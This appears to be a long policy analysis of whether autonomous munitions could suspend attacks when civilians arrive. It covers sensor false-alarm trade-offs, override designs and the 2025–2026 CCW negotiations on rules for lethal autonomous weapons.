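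A governor that weighs civilian harm against military importance could treat the family in the farmland case like the people in the taxi. It will sometimes approve a strike predicted to kill bystanders, depending on the numbers in its table. Arkin's team invented those numbers for the demonstration. The team also assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets accurately, so the tests show only that the rules work when the software receives correct information. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such a project, and he did not know whether the Defense Department would use it.

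Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a simpler design in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. They consider the governor's reasoning about proportionality too difficult and too prone to fatal errors. Their "minimally-just" weapon would instead have a short, fixed list of things not to hit, including protected symbols and sites, people surrendering and people who are hors de combat. People would still choose the target, but if the weapon detected something on the list that the planners had not expected, it would switch to a preset failsafe action.

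This is only a concept. In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott describe an earlier version, acknowledge that its recognition tasks range from easy to difficult, and say only that it would "potentially" include people who are hors de combat. Protected sites are the easiest to recognize because the weapon needs only their coordinates. In 2023, CNA described a system that the US aid agency was developing to send the locations of medical and cultural sites directly to military systems. A list of fixed sites would not protect a moving car.

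The short list also leaves out some of the people it is meant to save. Galliott and Scholz suggest that artificial intelligence might prevent a guided bomb from hitting a bridge while a passenger train is crossing, as one did at Grdelica. But ordinary trains and family cars carry no protected symbol and can't surrender. To spare them, the list would have to include civilians in general, which would bring back the recognition problem the short list was meant to avoid.

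Lewis and Ilachinski proposed an alert that would detect changes to identify people who appear near a target. A related function would compare newer images with those used for the original estimate of civilian harm, and might flag an extra car beside a building.

The radar in the farmland case has a crew, so a munition that held fire whenever it detected a person would almost never strike it. A munition that instead looked for change, by recording the scene on its first pass and holding fire only for newcomers, could strike the radar and still spare the family. However, it would not hold fire for civilians who were already there on the first pass, and it would hold fire for a soldier returning from a walk.

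Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest that a machine could pause an attack when certain risk factors are present. They built none of these functions, but they checked the ideas on paper against the Kabul drone strike and concluded that some might have helped. They saw no sign that militaries were seeking equipment to reduce civilian harm.

### Would anyone heed an alert?

Athena AI, a commercial Australian tool, is the closest to a working example of a weapon suspending its own attack. The engineering magazine Create Digital reports that Athena AI's developers trained it to identify civilians, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury. It can warn an operator that a person or object is protected, but it does not block the weapon, so the warning protects people only if someone acts on it.

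Researchers in Canberra ran experiments in 2024 with 81 trainee officers to test whether labels of this kind change decisions (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each played a remote gunner protecting soldiers on a scouting mission, watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels imitating Athena's, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

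The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. There was room for correct labels to help, because in one set of clips the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. But the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same experiments, limits the finding to simple situations in which people trust what they see.

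Automatic suspension doesn't depend on a link or on anyone heeding a warning, and it is faster. A supervisor could save the family only if the car stopped within the first three seconds of the 12-second dive. Software that checked once a second and needed 2.4 seconds to pull the munition out of the dive could save them even if the car stopped almost nine seconds into it, as long as the car was still in the camera's view.

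### Two defaults over farmland

The designer must choose what the weapon does when it can't tell whether civilians are present. It can strike unless it detects a civilian, or strike only if it confirms that there are none. The two rules would give the same result with a perfect sensor. But a munition that has only a radar seeker, which isn't suited to detecting civilians, would always strike under the first rule and never under the second.

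Suppose the farmland munition also has a camera, and the family stays in the car. The camera detects a car but no people. Under the first rule, the munition strikes unless its designers programmed it to treat cars as occupied. Under the second, it holds fire because the car might be occupied. It would also hold fire on a radar beside an empty barn, so a radar crew could protect itself by parking next to one.

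To compare the two rules, imagine 100 such radars, each with a 26% chance that a civilian is nearby, as in the earlier arrival model. Roofs, trees or parked vehicles prevent the camera from detecting anyone at 60 of them. At the other 40, the camera detects 95% of civilians and can tell them from the crew. The figures are illustrative and leave out false alarms.

| Rule | Strikes | Strikes with a civilian nearby |
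|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 26 |
| Strike unless the sensor detects a civilian | 90 | 16 |
| Strike only if the sensor confirms absence | 30 | 0.5 |

The first rule gives up few strikes, but it leaves more than half of the danger in place because it doesn't protect civilians where the camera's view is blocked. The second rule prevents nearly all the harm and gives up 60 more strikes, including 44 in which no civilian would have been near the radar.

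A weapon's response to uncertainty can depend on the risk to civilians. The Storm Shadow cruise missile, which flies to a target that people have already chosen, uses a thermal camera to identify the target just before its final dive. According to AIN's *Combat Debut for Typhoon/Storm Shadow Pairing* (2021), if the missile can't identify the target and the risk of collateral damage is high, it flies to a planned crash point. So a weapon already in service can abandon an attack by itself. But the camera checks only the target, so this wouldn't protect a family beside a correctly identified bunker.

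A weapon can also respond to a blocked view by looking again. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected them of laying a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. A munition could fly another circuit if smoke or a tree hid part of the area. If the view stayed blocked, or night had fallen and the munition had only an ordinary camera, it would still need one of the two defaults.

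### What false alarms cost

Suppose the munition checks for civilians once a second, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In ten minutes it makes 600 checks. If they are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.999^600, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one false suspension is about 45%.

The chance of a false suspension depends as much on how long the munition spends checking as on the false-alarm rate. It would be 91% if the munition checked throughout the 40-minute search, but 1.2% if it checked only during a 12-second dive. The munition has no attack to suspend until it finds a radar, so it could start checking then. If it checked during two 27-second circuits and the dive, the chance would be 6%.

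Real detectors may do far worse than 0.1%. Venkat and Anjali measured 0.14 false alarms per thermal image. If those alarms were scattered at random, a munition that checked 12 images during its dive would have an 81% chance of a false suspension. A higher threshold would reduce this chance but miss more people, and that detector already missed 45.5% of them.

Designers can instead require several detections in a row before the weapon suspends its attack. The table shows the effect of this rule at one check per second and a 0.1% false alarm rate. The last two columns give the chance that the rule stops a strike in time if one person is present throughout the dive and the munition can make nine checks before the last point at which it can stop.

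| Detections in a row | False suspension within ten minutes | Stopped in time, sensor misses 5% | Stopped in time, sensor misses 45.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.06% | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| 3 | Less than one in a million | 99.9% | 55% |

With a good sensor, requiring repeated detections adds little more than a second's delay for each extra detection. A poor sensor may not get three detections in a row before the dive ends, because each missed check restarts the count. Even with a good sensor, the car would have to stop within the first seven seconds of the dive to leave time for three detections, which take up to three seconds.

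The table is too optimistic because false alarms, like misses, tend to persist. Requiring several detections in a row filters out random image noise, but not an object such as a scarecrow, which keeps looking like a person from one second to the next. If one false alarm in ten came from such an object, the chance of a false suspension within ten minutes would be about 6%, however many detections in a row the rule required.

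The effect of a false suspension depends on what the weapon does next. If it abandons the attack permanently, a 45% failure rate means that an army needs 1.8 munitions for each attack it completes. If it flies one 27-second circuit and checks again, the average of 0.6 false alarms in ten minutes delays the attack by only 16 seconds. But a radar that transmits briefly and then moves may be gone by then, and aircraft that were relying on its destruction remain in danger.

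### Breaking off, waiting and coming back

The decision to suspend an attack must also reach the weapon's steering. The US Air Force tested a related system in December 2020, when an F-16 released two guided bombs that could communicate with each other and choose between targets under preloaded rules. The bombs identified the two highest-priority targets, but their navigation systems never received the new instructions because someone had loaded the wrong software. The bombs hit a preset fail-safe location instead, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

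A munition with the same fault could detect the family and decide to break off, but still hit the radar. The fail-safe location worked in this test because the bombs went there unless they received new instructions. A munition already diving at a radar would need to pull out by default unless its software kept confirming the attack.

The Air Force tested four of the bombs two months later. AFRL's stated aim is to let the weapons change their actions to "optimize mission success", not to spare civilians. After the first test, it had no plans to put the technology into service in that bomb. The tests are therefore evidence that weapons can change targets in flight under preset rules, but not that they can detect bystanders.

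Once the munition has pulled out, it can circle and wait. In the arrival model, visitors stay for ten minutes on average. If the car stops 25 minutes into a 40-minute search, the family has a 78% chance of leaving in the remaining 15 minutes, although someone else may arrive in the meantime. Waiting would therefore often spare the family and still allow the attack to go ahead.

The rule for resuming an attack needs as much care as the rule for stopping it. If the family walks into a barn, the camera no longer detects them, and a munition following a simple rule would treat the area as clear. Under a safer rule, it would resume the attack only if it had tracked the car or the people until they left the area of effects. It would also have to repeat the checks on the radar, because the crew might have surrendered. If the link worked, a person could decide whether to resume.

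A munition that runs out of time must crash somewhere. The crash point, like the target, must be free of people when the munition arrives, but the user can choose and study it in advance. If the crash point has one visitor every five hours, the chance that someone is there is about 3%, compared with 26% beside the radar. The munition must also disarm or destroy its warhead, which could otherwise kill whoever finds it.

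### How enemies might exploit it

An enemy who knows that the weapon holds fire near civilians has a reason to keep civilians, or things that look like them, close to a radar. The law forbids using people as shields, but some armed groups do it anyway. Human crews face the same tactic, but they can judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A weapon with a fixed rule can't make that judgement, so it holds fire even where the law would allow a strike, which makes the tactic more effective.

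Galliott and Scholz reply that faking protected status is already illegal, and that the Red Cross could help identify false symbols. Planners who had spotted the deception could then program the weapon so that the symbol would not trigger the failsafe. This could work for a symbol that has been on a roof for weeks, but not for something that appears while an unsupervised munition is searching. Galliott and Scholz also cite conflicting experiments on whether altered markings can fool recognition software, and accept that more research is needed.

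Their reply about attacks on the sensor is weaker. They argue that the function is not needed in that case because nothing entitled to protection would attack the weapon in self-defence. But the radar's defenders might blind the camera while the family was parked beside them, so an attack on the sensor does not rule out the presence of civilians.

An enemy exploiting the suspension function may do less harm by using decoys than by using real civilians. If a cheap decoy stops the weapon as reliably as a real person does, the enemy gains little by putting people in danger. Making the weapon better at recognising decoys would restore the incentive to use real civilians, who would be in great danger if the attacker responded by switching the function off.

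### Who can switch it off?

Frequent false alarms would give commanders a strong reason to disable the function. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposes safeguards against this. Two authorised people would have to approve any strike the system had blocked, after seeing which rules the strike appeared to break. The system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator could still stop a strike immediately.

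Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". This design would be safer for civilians, but an army that expected false alarms might refuse to buy it. Few armies seem likely to agree to have reports of possible war crimes sent abroad automatically, either.

The published logic also has a flaw, because an override simply reverses the governor's output. Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator overrides it. If the family then arrives and the governor's output changes to "do not fire", the override turns that into permission to fire. The requirement for two people might catch the error, but a separate stop command that always took priority would remove it.

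Someone could also weaken the function without overriding it, by raising the detection threshold until the weapon hardly ever suspended an attack. The function would still appear to be on. Locking the threshold before each mission and recording any change would make this harder to hide, but an army under pressure could still approve a higher threshold for every mission.

### An added check, or a reason to strike?

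The best argument for suspension functions is that many current munitions don't check for bystanders. In the farmland case, a radar-seeking munition strikes with a civilian nearby 26 times in 100. Adding a detector that missed 45.5% of people would reduce that to about 12 times in 100. This improvement wouldn't require a perfect sensor or a way to automate proportionality judgments. If everything else stays the same, the function can only prevent strikes, and its mistakes usually spare a target rather than kill a bystander.

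States may even have a legal reason to adopt this function. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies argues that the duty of constant care applies to governments as well as to individual commanders, and that it includes giving forces better technology, such as systems that flag unexpected civilians. Margulies accepts that what the duty requires varies with a state's resources. The argument therefore supports adding the function where a state can afford it, but doesn't imply that every weapon without it is unlawful.

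But a commander who trusts the weapon to suspend its own attack may use it in busier places. Suppose an army's munitions lack this function, and it uses them only where one person arrives every five hours, so the chance of a civilian near the target after 25 minutes is 3%. It then adds the function and moves to an area with two arrivals an hour. If the sensor misses 45.5% of people, 14% of strikes would have a civilian nearby. To keep the risk at 3%, the sensor would have to miss fewer than about 9% of people.

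The sensor may also miss more people in the new place, as detectors did on unfamiliar ground. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* illustrates how reliability depends on the environment with a rifle that may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethical situations (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). To be useful here, such a benchmark would have to report results separately for each kind of place.

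The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) argues that military AI has been associated with more civilian casualties in recent wars, which is a reason for caution about claims that AI will make war more humane. But this correlation doesn't establish that AI caused the harm, since armies that bomb more heavily may also use more AI. Tools that help to find targets also differ from a function that can only stop a strike.

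When the suspension function is an added safeguard, the user chooses the same area, time and precautions as they would without it, and the function catches some of what they miss. When it is a substitute for those decisions, the user launches partly because of it. This second use is incompatible with the ICRC's view that a technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. A simple test is whether the user would still launch the weapon after learning that the function was broken.

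Arkin's governor replaces more human judgement than the other proposals, because it decides how many civilian deaths a target is worth. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns that relying too heavily on computer models can displace the judgement that lawful proportionality decisions need, and may make civilian harm seem normal. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, objects more broadly to delegating decisions on force to machines. That objection is weaker against a function that only cancels strikes.

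But even the simplest function can become a substitute, depending on how people use it. In the farmland case, the function lowers the chance that a strike has a civilian nearby from 26% to 14% if the user would have launched the munition anyway. If the user launches it only because it can suspend its own attack, that chance rises from zero to 14%.

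## What rules have governments written or proposed?

Apart from the treaties on mines, hardly any binding international rules deal specifically with autonomous weapons. The CCW expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its drafts limit where, when and against what a weapon may operate, and provide for a way to switch it off. The December 2025 version would probably still have allowed the farmland strike, because it contained no express duty to watch for arriving civilians or react to them. Norway and the United States each proposed wording on this in September 2026. In November, governments gave the experts two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

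### The December 2025 draft

The expert group, officially abbreviated to GGE on LAWS, worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. States should ensure this through measures that include the following:

- People operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
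- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

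The farmland munition could formally meet most of these conditions. Its user has limited it to one type of target, 40 minutes and 12 square kilometres, and it can strike only once. The target, an air-defence radar, is a military object. A boundary on the munition's digital map might count as a "defined perimeter", since the draft doesn't mention fences or guards.

A munition with a self-destruct timer but no data link would also satisfy the fourth measure because of the "and/or", although the timer wouldn't protect the family in the car.

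The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). The phrase "as required by IHL" ties the prohibition to existing law, so a commander who believes that existing law permits accepting a 26% chance of a bystander near the radar could believe that the draft permits it too.

### What changed during 2026

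The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The group adopted the final report on 4 September.

By July, the chair had dropped the fifth measure. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that without it, users are no longer restricted to objectives that are military by nature. This matters for vehicles that return to civilian use, but not for a radar.

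The other four measures were still in the draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September. They included limits on time, space and the number of engagements, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the July draft as it stood or strengthen it.

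The chair then offered states a weaker version, which dropped the limit on the number of engagements. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway argued that a weapon is more likely to keep doing what its commander intended if it needs fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements. Each authorisation would also give someone a reason to check the area again.

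### The argument over changing circumstances

Norway had a larger objection to the chair's wording, which seemed to suggest that a decision made before activation is always enough. Norway said the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change, according to an automatic transcript of the afternoon session on 1 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

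Ireland had proposed that people must keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon. Norway wanted to add "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Of the wording states discussed that afternoon, Norway's addition comes closest to describing the family's arrival.

Singapore replied that Ireland's proposal seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. In air defence, it said, threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against a rule that ignores the time available, but it is weaker for the farmland search, which lasts 40 minutes and so leaves more time to intervene.

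Finland wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". It pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and said that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort at any point. The second claim is too optimistic, because a munition in a steep dive needs seconds to pull out and may not have detected anyone.

Norway answered that it wasn't asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. The effect on the farmland case therefore depends on whether the law requires a judgement during the search, which is unsettled. If it does, as Norway believes, an army could use a munition there only if people could recall it or the munition itself could act on the change.

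Pakistan stated the disagreement most clearly by distinguishing care from capacity. A commander who studied the farmland diligently before launch has complied with a rule that requires only care, whatever the munition can do afterwards. Under a rule that requires capacity, the same commander also needs a way to affect the strike if circumstances change after launch.

### The American proposal

The United States opposes binding new rules, but its delegation told the group that it understood the concern about long gaps between human judgements and a weapon's effects. It suggested adding measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene.

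The proposal's measures apply only "to the extent feasible" and only as necessary under the existing rules on attacks. The delegation explained that three things are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It did not include intervening in the weapon's operation, because that is sometimes not feasible.

If the munition in the farmland example has a working link and someone is free to watch, the American wording supports an order to break off the attack when the expected harm becomes excessive, which existing law already requires. If the army bought a munition without a link, intervention isn't feasible and the wording adds nothing, unless feasibility also covers the earlier choice of weapon.

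The United States also wanted to change the rule on deactivation. It rejected "in a timely manner" because the laws of war set no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed that users neutralise or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated", a phrase taken from the rules on mines. The proposed rule would apply if a ceasefire began 20 minutes into the search, but not if the family's car entered the area, because destroying the radar would still serve the original purpose.

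The United States took a stricter position than the chair's draft on one point. The draft required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, while the United States said that they must actually do so as the law requires. Under a rule about ability alone, an army could fit every munition with a working link and assign no one to supervise it. The ICRC accepted "can" as part of a minimum standard, and used it to argue that states had no reason to weaken the measures further.

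Other states wanted even looser wording. Israel proposed introducing the measures with "can include, where appropriate", and said that design, planning and the decision to activate may be enough to exercise human judgement. China found the references to duration and area too restrictive. It proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

### What the final report contains

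Two days later, a revised draft left out a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Cuba, New Zealand and Chile objected, according to a second United Nations transcript. Ukraine had asked the day before, in another transcribed UN session, whether the paragraph was meant as an absolute ban like those on weapons of mass destruction. The paragraph wouldn't have stopped anyone from buying the farmland munition, because an army could lawfully use it in an empty desert.

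The final text also omitted references to design, development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). A day earlier, Peru had praised the draft's requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

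Losing those requirements matters more for sensors than for the rule on deactivation. An army that had to show its weapons were reliable would have had a reason to measure how often their sensors fail to detect people. A week later, the chair told governments that the report still requires users to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This could cover detection failures, but it would be easier to meet than the lost requirements without measuring them.

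The transcript of that presentation, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records the chair describing a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for exercising it. Neither the presentation nor Human Rights Watch's summary mentions a duty to watch for civilians or suspend an attack. Both are too general to show whether the American measure was kept. Even if it was, it would have applied only where feasible.

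Just before the adoption, Türkiye told the group that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct human control, as another United Nations transcript records. It also said that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has. A state that reads the report this way would not have to change how it uses the farmland munition.

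The report's most detailed result is a shared description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by Sari on EJIL:Talk!, quotes the description, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

The chair explained that the description covers weapons according to their capabilities, whatever purpose they were designed for. A munition with both an autonomous mode and an operator-controlled mode would therefore qualify. So would one that searches for any radar of a certain class, since the weapon itself determines which radar to strike. But the chair distinguished a class of targets from a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A munition sent after a known radar battery might therefore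 fall outside the description, even though a civilian car could just as easily stop beside that battery.

Sari warns that the description may also be too broad. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" parts, while "operating together" could cover a loose network of sensors and software that changes from one strike to the next. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. This could benefit bystanders if the review covered the surveillance drone that might have seen the car and the drone's connection to the munition.

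### Proposals from the ICRC and individual governments

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions, both of which would go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

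Neither addition would protect the family, because the munition is searching for a radar, which is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's wider treaty proposals would protect the family, because they rule out use where civilians are present and require effective human supervision. The ICRC did not include those two restrictions in the additions it proposed in August.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

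This rule governs what the weapon itself does, so it is the closest in form to a suspension function. But the family's arrival triggers it only if the commander has made the absence of bystanders a constraint and the weapon can detect them. The munition with only a radar seeker would not detect the family and would continue its dive. The directive is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without consulting other governments.

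Earlier proposals differed in the same way as the 2026 ones. In 2023, the United States and several allies, including Australia, Britain and Japan, submitted draft articles setting out prohibitions and other measures based on existing law. A mostly Latin American group of states submitted a draft protocol that would ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. That ban would cover the farmland munition if "meaningful" control requires that someone can still intervene after launch, but not if careful planning is enough.

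| Text | Limits set in advance | Human supervision | Ability to deactivate | Duty to suspend when civilians appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Target types, time, area, number of engagements; defined perimeter; military objects only | Chain of command, but no express duty to watch | Timely deactivation, or a self-acting mechanism | None stated |
| July 2026 draft, as Human Rights Watch describes it | Target types, time, area, number of engagements | Oversight by a chain of command | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | None listed |
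| Norway's proposal, September 2026 | Supports all the July limits | Direct or indirect, but people must be able to act on their judgement | Follows from that ability | Implied when the law requires reassessment |
| US proposal, September 2026 | Measures that limit harm, such as time, place and target type | Monitoring where feasible | Where feasible, once the military purpose has ended | Suspend or cancel where feasible and legally necessary |
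| ICRC's wider treaty proposals | Only military objectives by nature; no civilians present; limits on time, area and strikes | Required, with the ability to intervene in time | Required | Relies mainly on existing law |
| US directive, 2023 version | Time, area and other constraints that the commander intends | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Clear procedures for operators | Only if civilian presence breaches a constraint |

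Only two of these texts would clearly or probably forbid using the farmland munition if it has no data link and can't detect bystanders. The ICRC's exclusion of civilians would forbid launching it, because farms and roads bring civilians into the area. Norway's wording would probably forbid it too, if Norway's reading of constant care is right. The American proposal and the general clauses on control mostly restate the existing duty to take feasible precautions. The December draft's limits on time and area would make users write down figures, but none of the drafts sets a maximum, as the ICRC pointed out when it defended the limits as modest.

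### Why some states want binding rules and others don't

Austria told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states need legal clarity, because a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. It added that another round of talks without a negotiating mandate wouldn't resolve what three years of talks had left open. Sri Lanka argued in the expert group that existing legal frameworks were not designed for algorithmic warfare. It called the word "indirect" a loophole, since it would let programming before a mission replace real-time supervision.

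Supporters of a treaty also fear that autonomous weapons are spreading faster than the talks are progressing. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The number ready to negotiate from the expert group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch put the final figure at 76.

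Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the same preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully and that states themselves should choose the forms of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harmful effects of using force, but offered no evidence. Israel also considers existing law sufficient.

The United States objects that "human judgment and control" is a new term and not a legal requirement, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society newsletter on the talks published by Reaching Critical Will. The United States argued that states interpret such phrases differently, so the group should describe existing duties in detail and list specific measures that carry them out. Reuters reported in a March 2026 story, published by ThePrint, that both Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument because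 they consider existing law adequate.

The American criticism of the phrase is fair. On one afternoon in September, Israel worried that it implied continuous supervision, while Norway insisted that it didn't. "Suspend or cancel an engagement" is a much clearer instruction for an officer. But the claim that existing law is adequate is weak where civilians arrive after activation, because governments and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and whether anyone must watch it. A treaty that only repeated Article 57 would not settle that disagreement. To do so, states would have to specify when users must be able to intervene, and accept that some of their weapons would fail that requirement in populated areas.

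### The November 2026 conference

The final report left the next step to a review conference in Geneva, where the CCW's member states were to decide by consensus. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC issued a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging governments not to delay if people are to keep meaningful control over force.

The 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Under the compromise described in The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draw up an instrument, and states will decide later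 whether it binds them. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

This goes further than another round of discussion, because the experts now have to produce rules and not just elements of them. But the states that weakened the September report can do so again if the group keeps working by consensus. To be adopted, a clause like Norway's would have to overcome objections from states that already considered Ireland's milder version unworkable.

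Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing and requires the UN to convene a negotiating conference if a majority of member states agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65. Human Rights Watch counted 70 member states in favour of negotiations in September, which would be enough if nearly all of them were willing to proceed over American and Russian objections. Some may not be, since they backed negotiations in a forum that normally works by consensus. A protocol adopted this way would bind only the states that joined it, so a country that stayed out could still send munitions over farmland with no way to recall them.
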